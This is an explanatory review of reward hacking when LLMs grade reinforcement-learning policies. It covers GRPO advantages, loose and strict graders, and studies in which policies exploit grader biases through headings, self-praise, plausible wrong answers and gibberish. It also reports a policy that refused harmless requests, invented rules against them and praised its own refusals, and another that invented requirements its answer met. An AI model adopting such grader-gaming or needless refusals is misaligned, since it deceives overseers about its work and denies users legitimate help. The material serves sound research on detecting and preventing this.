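# Reward hacking under LLM-graded rewards: why loose and strict graders are used in different training stages

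## What is an LLM-graded reward, and what does it mean to hack it?

An LLM-graded reward is a score that one large language model (LLM) gives to another model's answer during reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the *policy*, attempts a task many times. The *grader*, which papers also call a judge, verifier or generative reward model, scores each attempt. The training program then changes the policy so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers do this late in a language model's training, once it can already write fluently.

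With this method, the policy can learn to produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. How much a stricter or looser grader can limit reward hacking depends on how training uses the grades to update the policy.

### One training step

For example, a prompt might ask for the proof of a theorem. The policy writes several answers, which differ because a language model chooses each word partly by chance. The grader grades each answer, and the training program subtracts the group's average grade from each grade. The program then updates the policy's parameters to make answers above the average more probable and answers below it less probable. A training run repeats this for hundreds of steps or more.

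*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model in this way to write proofs for olympiad problems. The model wrote 16 proofs for each of the 64 problems in a batch, 1,024 in all, and a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, graded every proof.

The comparison within a group comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to supply the baseline for judging each answer. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's own average. The result for each answer is its *advantage*:

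Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

Here rᵢ is the grade of answer i and G is the number of answers in the group. The original GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's grades. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping that division because it biases the optimisation. Both versions are in use.

Suppose the grader marks four answers 1, 0, 0, 1. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5. The standard deviation is also 0.5, and dividing by it gives +1, −1, −1, +1. Other patterns of grades lead to quite different pushes:

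| Grades | Average | Advantages | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, +0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no update |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no update |

When only one answer in a group passes, GRPO pushes the policy strongly toward it, whether or not it deserved to pass. If all the answers get the same grade, the policy learns nothing from them. Bay and Yearick (2026) proved an exact version of this for grades of 0 and 1 in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers pass, the GRPO update equals the contrast between the passing and failing answers, multiplied by the standard deviation of the grades, √(k(G − k)) / G. In a group of four, that multiplier is 0.5 for two passes, 0.43 for one and 0 for none.

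In the basic form of GRPO, the whole answer gets one grade, and every word receives the same advantage. This matters for hacking because, if a proof passes, the update reinforces any boastful closing sentence along with the key lemma.

### Why a language model does the grading

Many tasks do not need an LLM as grader. A short program can compare the last line of the policy's solution to a mathematics problem with a numerical answer key, and another can run the policy's code against a set of tests. These programs make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and so may not treat 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. But such programs take little compute, and their results do not depend on how persuasive the answer sounds.

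In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) moved beyond answer keys because a model can reach the right number through faulty logic or lucky errors, and because many theorems have no numerical answer. They trained an LLM to give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omits details, and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. They then used that grade as the main reward for training a policy to write proofs.

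Essays and medical advice pose the same difficulty. *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026) covers feedback on student essays, and no single yes-or-no rule can settle whether such feedback is good. The usual solution is a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, often with a weight for each. An LLM decides separately whether the answer meets each criterion, and the training program combines the decisions into one number. The rubrics in QED-Nano resembled an examiner's marking scheme. For one problem, the rubric divided seven points into one for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded and two for showing that it is periodic. It also listed claims that earn no points and capped a particular incomplete argument at five points. Partial credit lets two failed proofs receive different grades, so the policy can learn from a group in which no attempt solved the problem.

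Rubrics extend reinforcement learning well beyond mathematics and code, but they also make it strongly dependent on the quality of the verifier, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes.

### The true reward and the grader's score

The *true reward* of an answer is the score it would get if someone could measure what the designers want without error. The policy never trains on that. It trains on the grader's score, and Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the relation between the two with a simple sum:

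grader's score = true reward + bias + noise

Noise is accidental variation in the score, such as when the same model grades the same answer twice and gives different scores. Bias is the part of the score that comes from features the designers did not mean to reward, such as length, a flattering tone or self-praise. The policy can exploit a bias by writing longer answers or praising them, but it cannot exploit purely random noise.

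Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training that drives the average bias up while the average true reward stays flat or falls, so the grader's score rises without the true reward rising. Suppose a policy's answers average 0.60 in true reward and 0.05 in bias at step 100, and 0.50 and 0.35 at step 400. The grader's score, which is the sum of the two, has risen from 0.65 to 0.85, so the training chart appears to show improvement even though the true reward has fallen.

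Reward hacking happens over the course of training, as the policy produces more and more of whatever the grader overrates. A grading mistake alone is not hacking, since every grader misjudges some answers and many of those errors never become more common.

For open-ended tasks, the true reward in this definition can't be observed, so researchers have to approximate it. One way is to use a *reference panel* of stronger graders, or an answer key, that is kept out of training and used only to check whether a rising score reflects real improvement. Wang and colleagues instead added a known bias to the reward. They added 0.5 to an ordinary LLM judge's score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as self-praise, so that they could track the legitimate and illegitimate parts of the reward separately. However, the "legitimate" part still came from an LLM, with whatever biases that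 model already had.

The true reward also depends partly on what the designers want. Gupta and Joshi point out that when a grader rewards a right answer reached through flawed steps, that is an error only if the designers want valid reasoning and not just right answers.

### False passes and false rejections

A grader that only passes or fails answers can make two kinds of error, passing a bad answer or failing a good one. For example, it might grade two short proofs that the sum of two odd numbers is even.

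- **Proof A.** An odd number has the form 2a + 1. So the sum of two odd numbers is (2a + 1) + (2a + 1) = 2(2a + 1), which is even.
- **Proof B.** Let the numbers be 2a + 1 and 2b + 1, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

Proof A is flawed because it uses one letter for both numbers, so it covers only an odd number added to itself (3 + 3, but not 3 + 5). Proof B is sound. If a grader accepts Proof A, that is a *false pass*. If it rejects Proof B, perhaps because the proof never states that a + b + 1 is a whole number, that is a *false rejection*. A program that checked only the last line couldn't tell the two proofs apart, since both end in the same true conclusion.

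*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two common patterns in false passes. The grader may repeat the faulty reasoning in its own analysis and endorse it, or it may supply the missing argument itself and pass the proof without recording the gap. A grader that wrote "2b + 1" into its analysis of Proof A would be doing the second.

The more common terms, false positive and false negative, are confusing in this literature. Gupta and Joshi use "false positive" to mean accepting a wrong answer, while Naik and colleagues use it to mean rejecting a correct proof.

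### Loose graders and strict graders

A *loose grader* passes answers with gaps or partial success, while a *strict grader* passes only answers in which it finds no fault. The strict grader passes less bad work but rejects more good work.

Models differ in how strictly they grade, even on the same task. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had models judge 888 proofs in university-level mathematics that experts had already checked. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. The benchmark favours plausible proofs on which an earlier verifier had given conflicting verdicts, so error rates on ordinary proofs are probably lower. GPT-5.5 was the stricter grader, and also the more accurate one on a measure that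 weighs both kinds of error equally. Strictness and accuracy are still separate properties, because a grader that only becomes stricter accepts fewer invalid proofs but also rejects more valid ones, whereas a more accurate grader can reduce both errors.

A designer can change a grader's strictness by rewriting its instructions, without changing the model. Naik and colleagues wrote a range of prompts for grading proofs. Their "Extreme Skeptic" prompt starts from the assumption that the proof is wrong and includes the instructions "Challenge every claim. Accept nothing on faith." A milder prompt also calls for scepticism but adds that "small gaps that are trivially fillable are acceptable". Only the milder prompt lets the grader excuse the remark about whole numbers that Proof B leaves unstated.

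In a comparison of twelve grading prompts on GPT-OSS-120B, using 1,000 proofs with human grades, the stricter prompts missed fewer errors but rejected more correct proofs, up to 37.3% of them under one prompt. Harsh instructions did not guarantee that the model found the real flaw. In a separate test on 140 flawed proofs, the model identified the right error in 108 when given the Extreme Skeptic prompt.

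The same effect appears with numerical marks. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had LLMs mark 570 students' answers to a 35-point programming exam and compared their marks with the average of two human graders. One inexpensive Gemini model averaged 4.01 points above the human average with a lenient preamble and 5.44 points below it with a strict one.

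That model stayed usable, but the strict preamble raised the average error of 14 of 17 openly available models to 8 points or more. Three of them gave almost every student zero. The cause was two sentences that told the model to withhold credit, including "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping those sentences did not fix a grader that had stopped awarding marks. On a second exam, the same preamble brought seven of the 17 models closer to the human marks because they had been too generous before.

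These grades were for student exams, and no policy trained on them. But if a grader collapsed during training and gave every answer zero, every answer in a group would have the same score and the policy would receive no update. Instructions are thus a crude control for strictness, and a designer has to test them on the model and task at hand.

A designer can also control how strict the reward is by changing how verdicts are converted into rewards. Shao and colleagues use a three-level scale that gives a proof with omitted details half the reward. Giving such a proof no reward would make the reward stricter without changing the verdicts.

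### Loose first, strict later

In the loose-then-strict scheme, training starts with a loose grader, so that a weak policy's partly successful answers earn some reward and the grades within a group of answers differ. Training later switches to a strict grader, and an answer passes only if more than half of several independent gradings pass it, so that flawed answers no longer earn reward.

Qu and colleagues suggested an idea similar to the first, "gradually tightening rubric penalties during training", as future work on QED-Nano, but did not test it. The question for the scheme as a whole is whether a policy trained in this order gets a higher true reward than one trained with the same grader throughout.

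## How does a model learn to fool its grader?

A policy learns to fool its grader through the same updates that improve its answers. Some answers happen to have a feature that the grader overrates, such as section headings or a confident last line. Those answers score slightly above the average of their group, so the update makes the feature more probable. The next batch then contains more answers with the feature, which the grader overrates again. This can happen without the policy planning it or having any information about how the grader works.

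Wang and colleagues divide the grader's score into true reward, bias and noise. Noise largely cancels out over many updates, while true reward and bias both build up. Which of these two grows faster depends a good deal on what the policy can already produce. Suppose a problem needs a lemma that the policy writes in one in 500 attempts, and the grader gives undeserved credit for a section headed "Verification", which the policy writes in one in 20. The updates will reinforce the heading about 25 times as often as the lemma.

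Hacking may start only late in a run. Often the true reward and the bias both rise at first, so the grader's score overstates a real improvement. Then the true reward levels off or falls while the bias keeps growing.

### Habits spread to new prompts, but single mistakes mostly do not

Many false passes have little effect beyond the prompt on which they occur. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", in 814 runs with various graders. On the training questions, the grader used to train a model passed that model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other graders did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so only 9% of the effect carried over.

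Another grader was built to make errors with no pattern. It passed an arbitrary but fixed 35% of possible wrong answers. After the policy was trained against it, the grader passed 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised wrong answers that the grader accepted. On new questions, it passed 35–36% of the policy's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

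By contrast, when a grader rewarded long answers, the policy wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. The policy can write more on any prompt, whereas a memorised wrong answer helps with only one. A policy can therefore exploit one grader much more than another with the same error rate if the first grader's errors share a feature that the policy can reproduce on every prompt.

### Why some biases take hold sooner than others

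Wang and colleagues added a known bias to the reward and measured how long the policy took to find it. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with each of four biases, both on following written instructions and on answering health questions. They dated the start of hacking to the training step by which two measures had crossed set thresholds: the gap between the biased and ordinary scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that had the feature the bias rewarded.

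Six of the eight runs ended in hacking, which began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues computed an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any run had started to hack. This is the odds that a successful answer has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful answer has it. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

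| Task | Feature that earned a bonus | Odds ratio | Hacking begins at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

One explanation is that updates reinforcing good answers also reinforce the features that appear in them. A feature with a high odds ratio therefore becomes common early, while one that appears mostly in poor answers has to spread despite those updates. The pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the bonus from 0.5 to 0.3 or 1.0, but six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule. They suspect that in the two runs without hacking, the policy produced the feature too rarely for the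 bonus to reinforce it.

Once hacking had begun, it usually accelerated within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which the model produced only 66% of the time even when a prompt asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Hacking could also make the model perform much worse. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without an added bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

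### Wrong answers that read like right ones

Stock phrases and fixed layouts are easy to spot, but a policy can also learn to write wrong solutions that look ordinary, which are harder to notice. Researchers can measure this on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because each problem has a numerical answer that they can hide from the grader.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model grade its own answers without the answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had passed to those it had failed. The grader's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 test problems, while true accuracy stayed near 0.20. Unlike GRPO, this method trains on pairs of answers, but the grader's verdict drives both in the same way. When Zhou replaced the verdict with a comparison against the answer key and changed nothing else, the gap between pass rate and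 accuracy did not grow, and accuracy rose by 0.03.

The new errors also fooled models that had taken no part in the training. A Llama model accepted 48% of the policy's wrong answers before the policy was trained and 57% afterwards. The share rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma model, and from 57% to 77% for a larger model from the policy's own family. The policy had therefore learned more than how to exploit the quirks of one grader.

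Zhou also derived how large the gap can get. Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the grader passes and m the share of right answers that it fails. Then

pass rate − a = (1 − a)f − a·m

The gap between the pass rate and the true accuracy a cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong. If accuracy is 0.20, a grader that passes every right answer and 90% of wrong ones gives a pass rate of 0.92, so the gap is 0.72. If accuracy is 0.84, the gap cannot exceed 0.16. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a format that left little room for reasoning. When the model could reason at length, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after training was only 0.09. So the most room for score inflation is in a policy that is weak at its task, which is the kind a loose first stage is supposed to help.

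Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, used GRPO to train policies of 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters against graders of 0.6 to 8 billion, in twelve pairings on the same problems. Average accuracy on held-out problems rose by no more than 0.04 in any pairing, but the graders accepted a growing share of answers in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. One 3-billion-parameter grader accepted 57% of the smaller policy's answers at the start and 91% at step 150, while the policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25. With a 1-billion-parameter grader, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 0.02.

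In one answer that the grader accepted, the policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The other answers Wang examined that fooled the grader were also fluent solutions that made an arithmetic mistake or set the problem up incorrectly.

A control run used the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, so the LLM graders had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy's accuracy rose by only 0.022, within the margin of error, so the short training run may explain why it did not improve under the LLM graders. The short run does not explain why its accuracy fell sharply under them, because accuracy stayed at about 0.32 with the answer key.

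Some graders were much easier to fool than others. Wang set each grader's threshold so that it passed 80% of correct answers at the start, then trained the smaller policy against three graders of similar size. After 100 to 150 steps, the share of wrong answers that passed had risen from 16% to 47% for the Qwen2.5 grader, from 28% to 76% for a Llama grader, and from 27% to 89% for an OLMo grader. Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger grader less. Wang points to a similar result in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where weakening the grader sped up the hacking.

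### A proof-writing model and a question-answering model

Reward hacking has also appeared in projects that weren't designed to study it. In *MaxProof*, the AI company MiniMax trained its M2 model to write mathematical proofs, which a single LLM grader scored against a rubric. The training scores kept improving, but the share of proofs that got at least 0.7 from this grader and at most 0.3 from an independent scorer rose from about 2.9% to 8.0% during training.

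Over the same period the proofs came to look alike. The visible part of a proof grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters. Between 70% and 80% of proofs ended up with numbered step headings and a section called "Verification". Openings such as "To prove" fell from about 80% of proofs to 10%, and "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. MiniMax also found proofs that replaced the difficult step with a phrase such as "it can be shown". Human readers caught these easily, but the grader sometimes gave them high scores.

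MiniMax concluded that the model had learned a style the grader preferred and had not become better at mathematics. The independent scores support the claim that false passes became more common, but they don't show that the new style caused them, since a model learning to write fuller proofs might also use more headings. MiniMax does not report grading the same proofs in a plainer style, which would have distinguished between the two explanations.

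The company later built a dashboard that tracks nine signals during training:

- the gap between training and evaluation scores
- an unusual split of scores into a high and a low cluster
- growth in the length of the answers or of the model's reasoning
- differences in score between proof problems and other problems
- convergence on one layout
- convergence on one opening
- how often the reasoning contains self-corrections beginning with "Wait"
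- phrases that stand in for a missing argument
- a combined hacking score

Most of these take little compute, but a change in length or layout shows only that the model's writing is changing. The comparison with an independent score comes closer to measuring whether the change is an improvement. After the M2 run, MiniMax also redesigned its grader for the next model, M3, to reduce false passes.

Su (2026) ran a test of style in *When the Judge Gets Played*. Su was training four models with four mixtures of rewards, 16 runs in all, for a project on when models should decline to answer. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, and GPT-4o graded its answers against the reference answers. After about 400 steps, the model's GPT-4o-graded accuracy on a different set, SimpleQA, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed anything similar.

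Su then searched for the reference answers in the model's responses to a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of these responses correct, far below the peak of the training curve, and Su does not explain the difference. Only 6.7% of all the responses contained the reference answer, and about 85% of the responses marked correct lacked it. (Su's summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the responses marked correct, but the table shows it is a share of all responses.) The untrained model had matched the reference 8.0% of the time, so training had not improved the model's knowledge.

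On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses now had section headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a made-up "key context" section. To test whether formatting affected the scores, Su had GPT-4o reformat several models' responses with headings and bullet points, without changing the answers, and then grade them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. When GPT-5 did the reformatting, that score rose to 20.0%, while the hacking model's score fell from 31.3% to 30.0%.

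This suggests that GPT-4o overrates structured answers in general and that the model learned to exploit this bias during training. One weakness is that a reformatting model might add correct facts of its own, and Su does not report checking the reformatted answers against the references. The case is still notable because the grader was fooled even though it had the reference answer, whereas many accounts of hacking concern graders that have to judge correctness without one.

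Su also graded the hacking model's responses five times. The share marked correct on SimpleQA stayed between 32% and 34%, and 95–97% of the responses got the same grade every time. The error was therefore almost entirely bias, so averaging repeated grades from the same grader would not have removed it.

Su later switched to a much shorter grading prompt, which asks only whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference, and has seen no hacking since. But only one run in 16 went wrong under the old prompt, so clean runs are weak evidence that the new prompt is safe.

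### Weak and strong graders

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much a better grader helps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and on science questions, each with its own rubric. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, with all other settings the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the answers during training, but its scores did not affect the reward.

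Before training, the strong grader agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of rubric criteria in both medicine and science. The weak grader agreed on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria.

To track hacking, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion as the rubric does. If the policy gains credit on 100 equally weighted criteria and all three members reject the same 65, the share is 65%.

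| Field | Weak grader, start to end | Strong grader, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

Most of the new credit was undeserved by the end of the weak-grader runs. The undeserved share rose during training with the weak grader but stayed roughly flat with the strong one. This trend is more informative than the level, because the measure also counts criteria on which the grader changed its verdict by chance. The medical result with the weak grader was much the same when the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters.

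Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses its own rubrics. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The weak grader's own score kept rising, so it gave no sign that training should stop. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the last check, where it scored 0.316. Each setting had only one run, so the exact figures could change on a repeat.

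Mahmoud and colleagues then sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by the type of mistake the grader made. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong grader made about one seventh as many of these mistakes, in almost the same proportions. All three are failures to enforce the criterion, so a stricter grader is a natural remedy to try.

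But applying the criteria strictly doesn't help if the criteria leave out something important. After the medical run with the strong grader, the panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they followed the rubric. When they judged overall quality without a rubric, they chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less relevant and less accurate.

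About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving out something undesirable. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding material, with little penalty for errors. Mahmoud and colleagues call this a correlation, not a demonstrated cause, because they did not train with rebalanced rubrics. The strong grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality in medicine and reduced it even more in science.

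### Graders that reason before they score

Another way to strengthen a grader is to have it write an analysis before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared such reasoning graders with graders that output a score directly. They trained smaller graders to imitate the 0 to 9 scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the standard of quality. They then used the smaller graders to train three policies on general requests.

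The policies hacked every grader that scored without reasoning. Their training scores approached 9, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. Larger graders, up to 14 billion parameters, raised the peak and delayed the fall but did not prevent it. With reasoning graders of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

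When Liu and colleagues read the answers, however, they found that one of the most successful policies had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests, made up a rule against them, and added a favorable assessment of the refusal. All of the 100 or so examples they inspected did this. They changed the grading prompt several times to warn against the strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still gave the answers high scores.

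The strategy also worked on another grader. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with a baseline model's, this 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of comparisons, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. The other two policies did not reach that level, and this one scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. But another policy, trained with a grader that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on hard prompts. It also relied on deception, such as inventing requirements that its own answer met.

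A reference panel can expose hacking if it rejects the answers that fool the training grader. In this experiment, however, the policy fooled both the training graders and the LLM that set the standard of quality, whose reasoning the graders had learned from. Judged by its scores alone, the policy would have looked like a great success. Using a panel from different model families gives some protection, but GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, and Zhou's wrong answers fooled graders from more than one family, so someone still has to read a sample of the answers.

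The grader's reasoning itself mattered. A 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning grader, which also received rubrics from gpt-oss-120b, agreed with that model slightly more closely than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning grader did (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement). Policies still hacked the non-reasoning grader in the ordinary way. Agreement on a fixed set of answers was therefore a poor guide to what would happen once a policy trained against the grader.

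### Can developers predict which flaw a policy will exploit?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found an even clearer case of a more accurate grader being easier to hack. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter grader that compared answers to mathematics problems with an answer key, and trained it to be more accurate. On difficult cases, it then recognised 62% of correct answers, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 iterations of reinforcement learning, the policy learned to get passes from the improved grader with a single symbol or gibberish, and training collapsed. The same training with the original grader did not collapse.

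This seems to conflict with Haosen Wang's finding that policies fooled the more accurate graders less deeply. But Wang's graders were general-purpose models not trained for grading, and the exploits were ordinary wrong solutions, which resemble the answers in an accuracy test. Such a test gives little information about how a grader will score gibberish.

The original grader also accepted many nonsense answers when Huang and colleagues presented them directly, so it had flaws that the policy never exploited. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed an explanation. A policy can only learn an exploit if it sometimes produces it and the grader sometimes passes it. They multiplied the two rates to get the *exposure* of each pattern:

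exposure = answers per training step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the grader passes

The runs had 256 answers per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and passes the grader 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6 rewarded answers per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.3% of answers but passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The second is the worse flaw in the grader, but the policy should exploit the first sooner because it is rewarded more often.

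Lyu and colleagues tested this on 14 kinds of empty answer, including stray symbols and bare claims of correctness. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these on its own in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they added empty answers to its earlier training at different rates. They then ran GRPO 36 times, using seven graders.

Twelve of these runs led to exploitation, and in all twelve the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the grader passed most often was exploited first in only six of them, and the pattern that the policy produced most often in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either the lower pass rate or the lower production rate. They recorded their predictions before training, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs.

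It also explains the result of Huang and colleagues. The improved grader passed the two most relevant patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, compared with 13% and 37% for the original. Lyu and colleagues ran training on hard problems with each grader, starting from the same policies, and saw exploitation in all three runs with the improved grader and in one of three with the original.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had rarely solved before training. On these problems, an accepted exploit is often the only passing answer in its group, so GRPO pushes the policy strongly toward it. In a group of eight, a lone passing answer has an advantage of about 2.5, but if seven answers pass, each has an advantage of only 0.35. In the runs, an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

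This has two opposing implications for a loose first stage. A grader that rewards a weak policy's partial successes raises the share of answers that pass, so each accepted exploit has a smaller advantage. But if it also accepts more exploits, their exposure rises. Lyu and colleagues did not vary grader strictness, so their runs do not show which effect would be larger.

Their method is practical for flaws that a developer already knows about. Before training starts, the developer samples a few thousand answers from the policy and tests the grader on each pattern. The method can't identify patterns that nobody has thought of, and a strategy like the invented rules that Liu and colleagues found might not appear in any sample from the starting policy. It also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first because the grader passed it more often and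 the policy was still occasionally producing it. In two cases, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy had exploited and repeated the run. Both times the policy exploited another pattern, and this began only 10 and 20 steps later than the first exploit had in the original runs.

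## What do false passes and false rejections do to training?

A false pass reinforces a bad answer, and a false rejection pushes the policy away from a good one. If these errors are random, training can tolerate many of them, and a short formula gives their average effect. The formula can be badly wrong if the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

### Random errors weaken the signal

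Suppose every answer is either right, with a true reward of 1, or wrong, with a true reward of 0. Let f again be the share of wrong answers that pass and m the share of right answers that fail, and suppose that chance alone decides which ones. Gupta and Joshi describe what follows for group-relative training:

1. A right answer gets an average grade of 1 − m, and a wrong answer gets an average grade of f.
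2. One expression covers both cases: average grade = f + (1 − f − m) × true reward.
3. The group's average grade is therefore f + (1 − f − m) × the group's average true reward.
4. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the lone f, because it adds the same amount to every answer.

What remains is

average advantage = (1 − f − m) × (true reward − group's average true reward)

Grading errors multiply the training signal by J = 1 − f − m, where f is the false-pass rate and m is the false-rejection rate. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that passes right and wrong answers equally often, from which the policy learns nothing on average. If J is negative, the grader passes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

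Two made-up graders show how the formula weighs the errors. The advantages are averages for a group of four answers, one of them right.

| Grader | False passes (f) | False rejections (m) | J | Right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| Loose | 18% | 0% | 0.82 | +0.615 | −0.205 |
| Strict | 2% | 30% | 0.68 | +0.51 | −0.17 |

By this measure, the loose grader is better for training, even though it passes nine times as many wrong answers. The formula counts a percentage point of false passes and a percentage point of false rejections equally, and the strict grader's two error rates add up to more.

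Real graders differ about as much. Gupta and Joshi cite an LLM grader that passed 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, which gives a J of 0.50. A rule-based checker on the same problems passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which gives a J of 0.90. On another set, a trained scoring model, AceMath-7B-RM, had 2.0% false passes and 39.2% false rejections, close to the made-up strict grader.

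### The balance depends on how often the policy is right

The formula is exact only for the version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the grades, which errors change too. In a large group that standard deviation is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the share of answers that pass. With the division, the average gap between the advantage of a right answer and that of a wrong one is J / √(P(1 − P)). For the same graders, this gives:

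| Share of the policy's answers that are right | Perfect grader | Loose grader | Strict grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 4.6 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

The strict grader now gives the stronger signal when the policy is weak. If only 5% of answers are right, the loose grader passes 22% of all answers, and more than three quarters of the answers it passes are wrong, compared with about a third for the strict grader. When most answers are right, false rejections weaken the signal more than false passes do, because there are many right answers to reject and few wrong ones to pass. The two graders give equally strong signals when about 28% of answers are right.

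The comparison also depends on group size. For the policy that is right 5% of the time, the strict grader still leads in groups of 16, by about 2.2 to 1.9. In groups of eight the two are nearly equal, partly because the strict grader leaves more groups with no passes.

This conflicts with the loose-then-strict order, which uses the loose grader while the policy is weak. The case for that order has to depend on partly right answers, which this model leaves out.

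### How much random error can training absorb?

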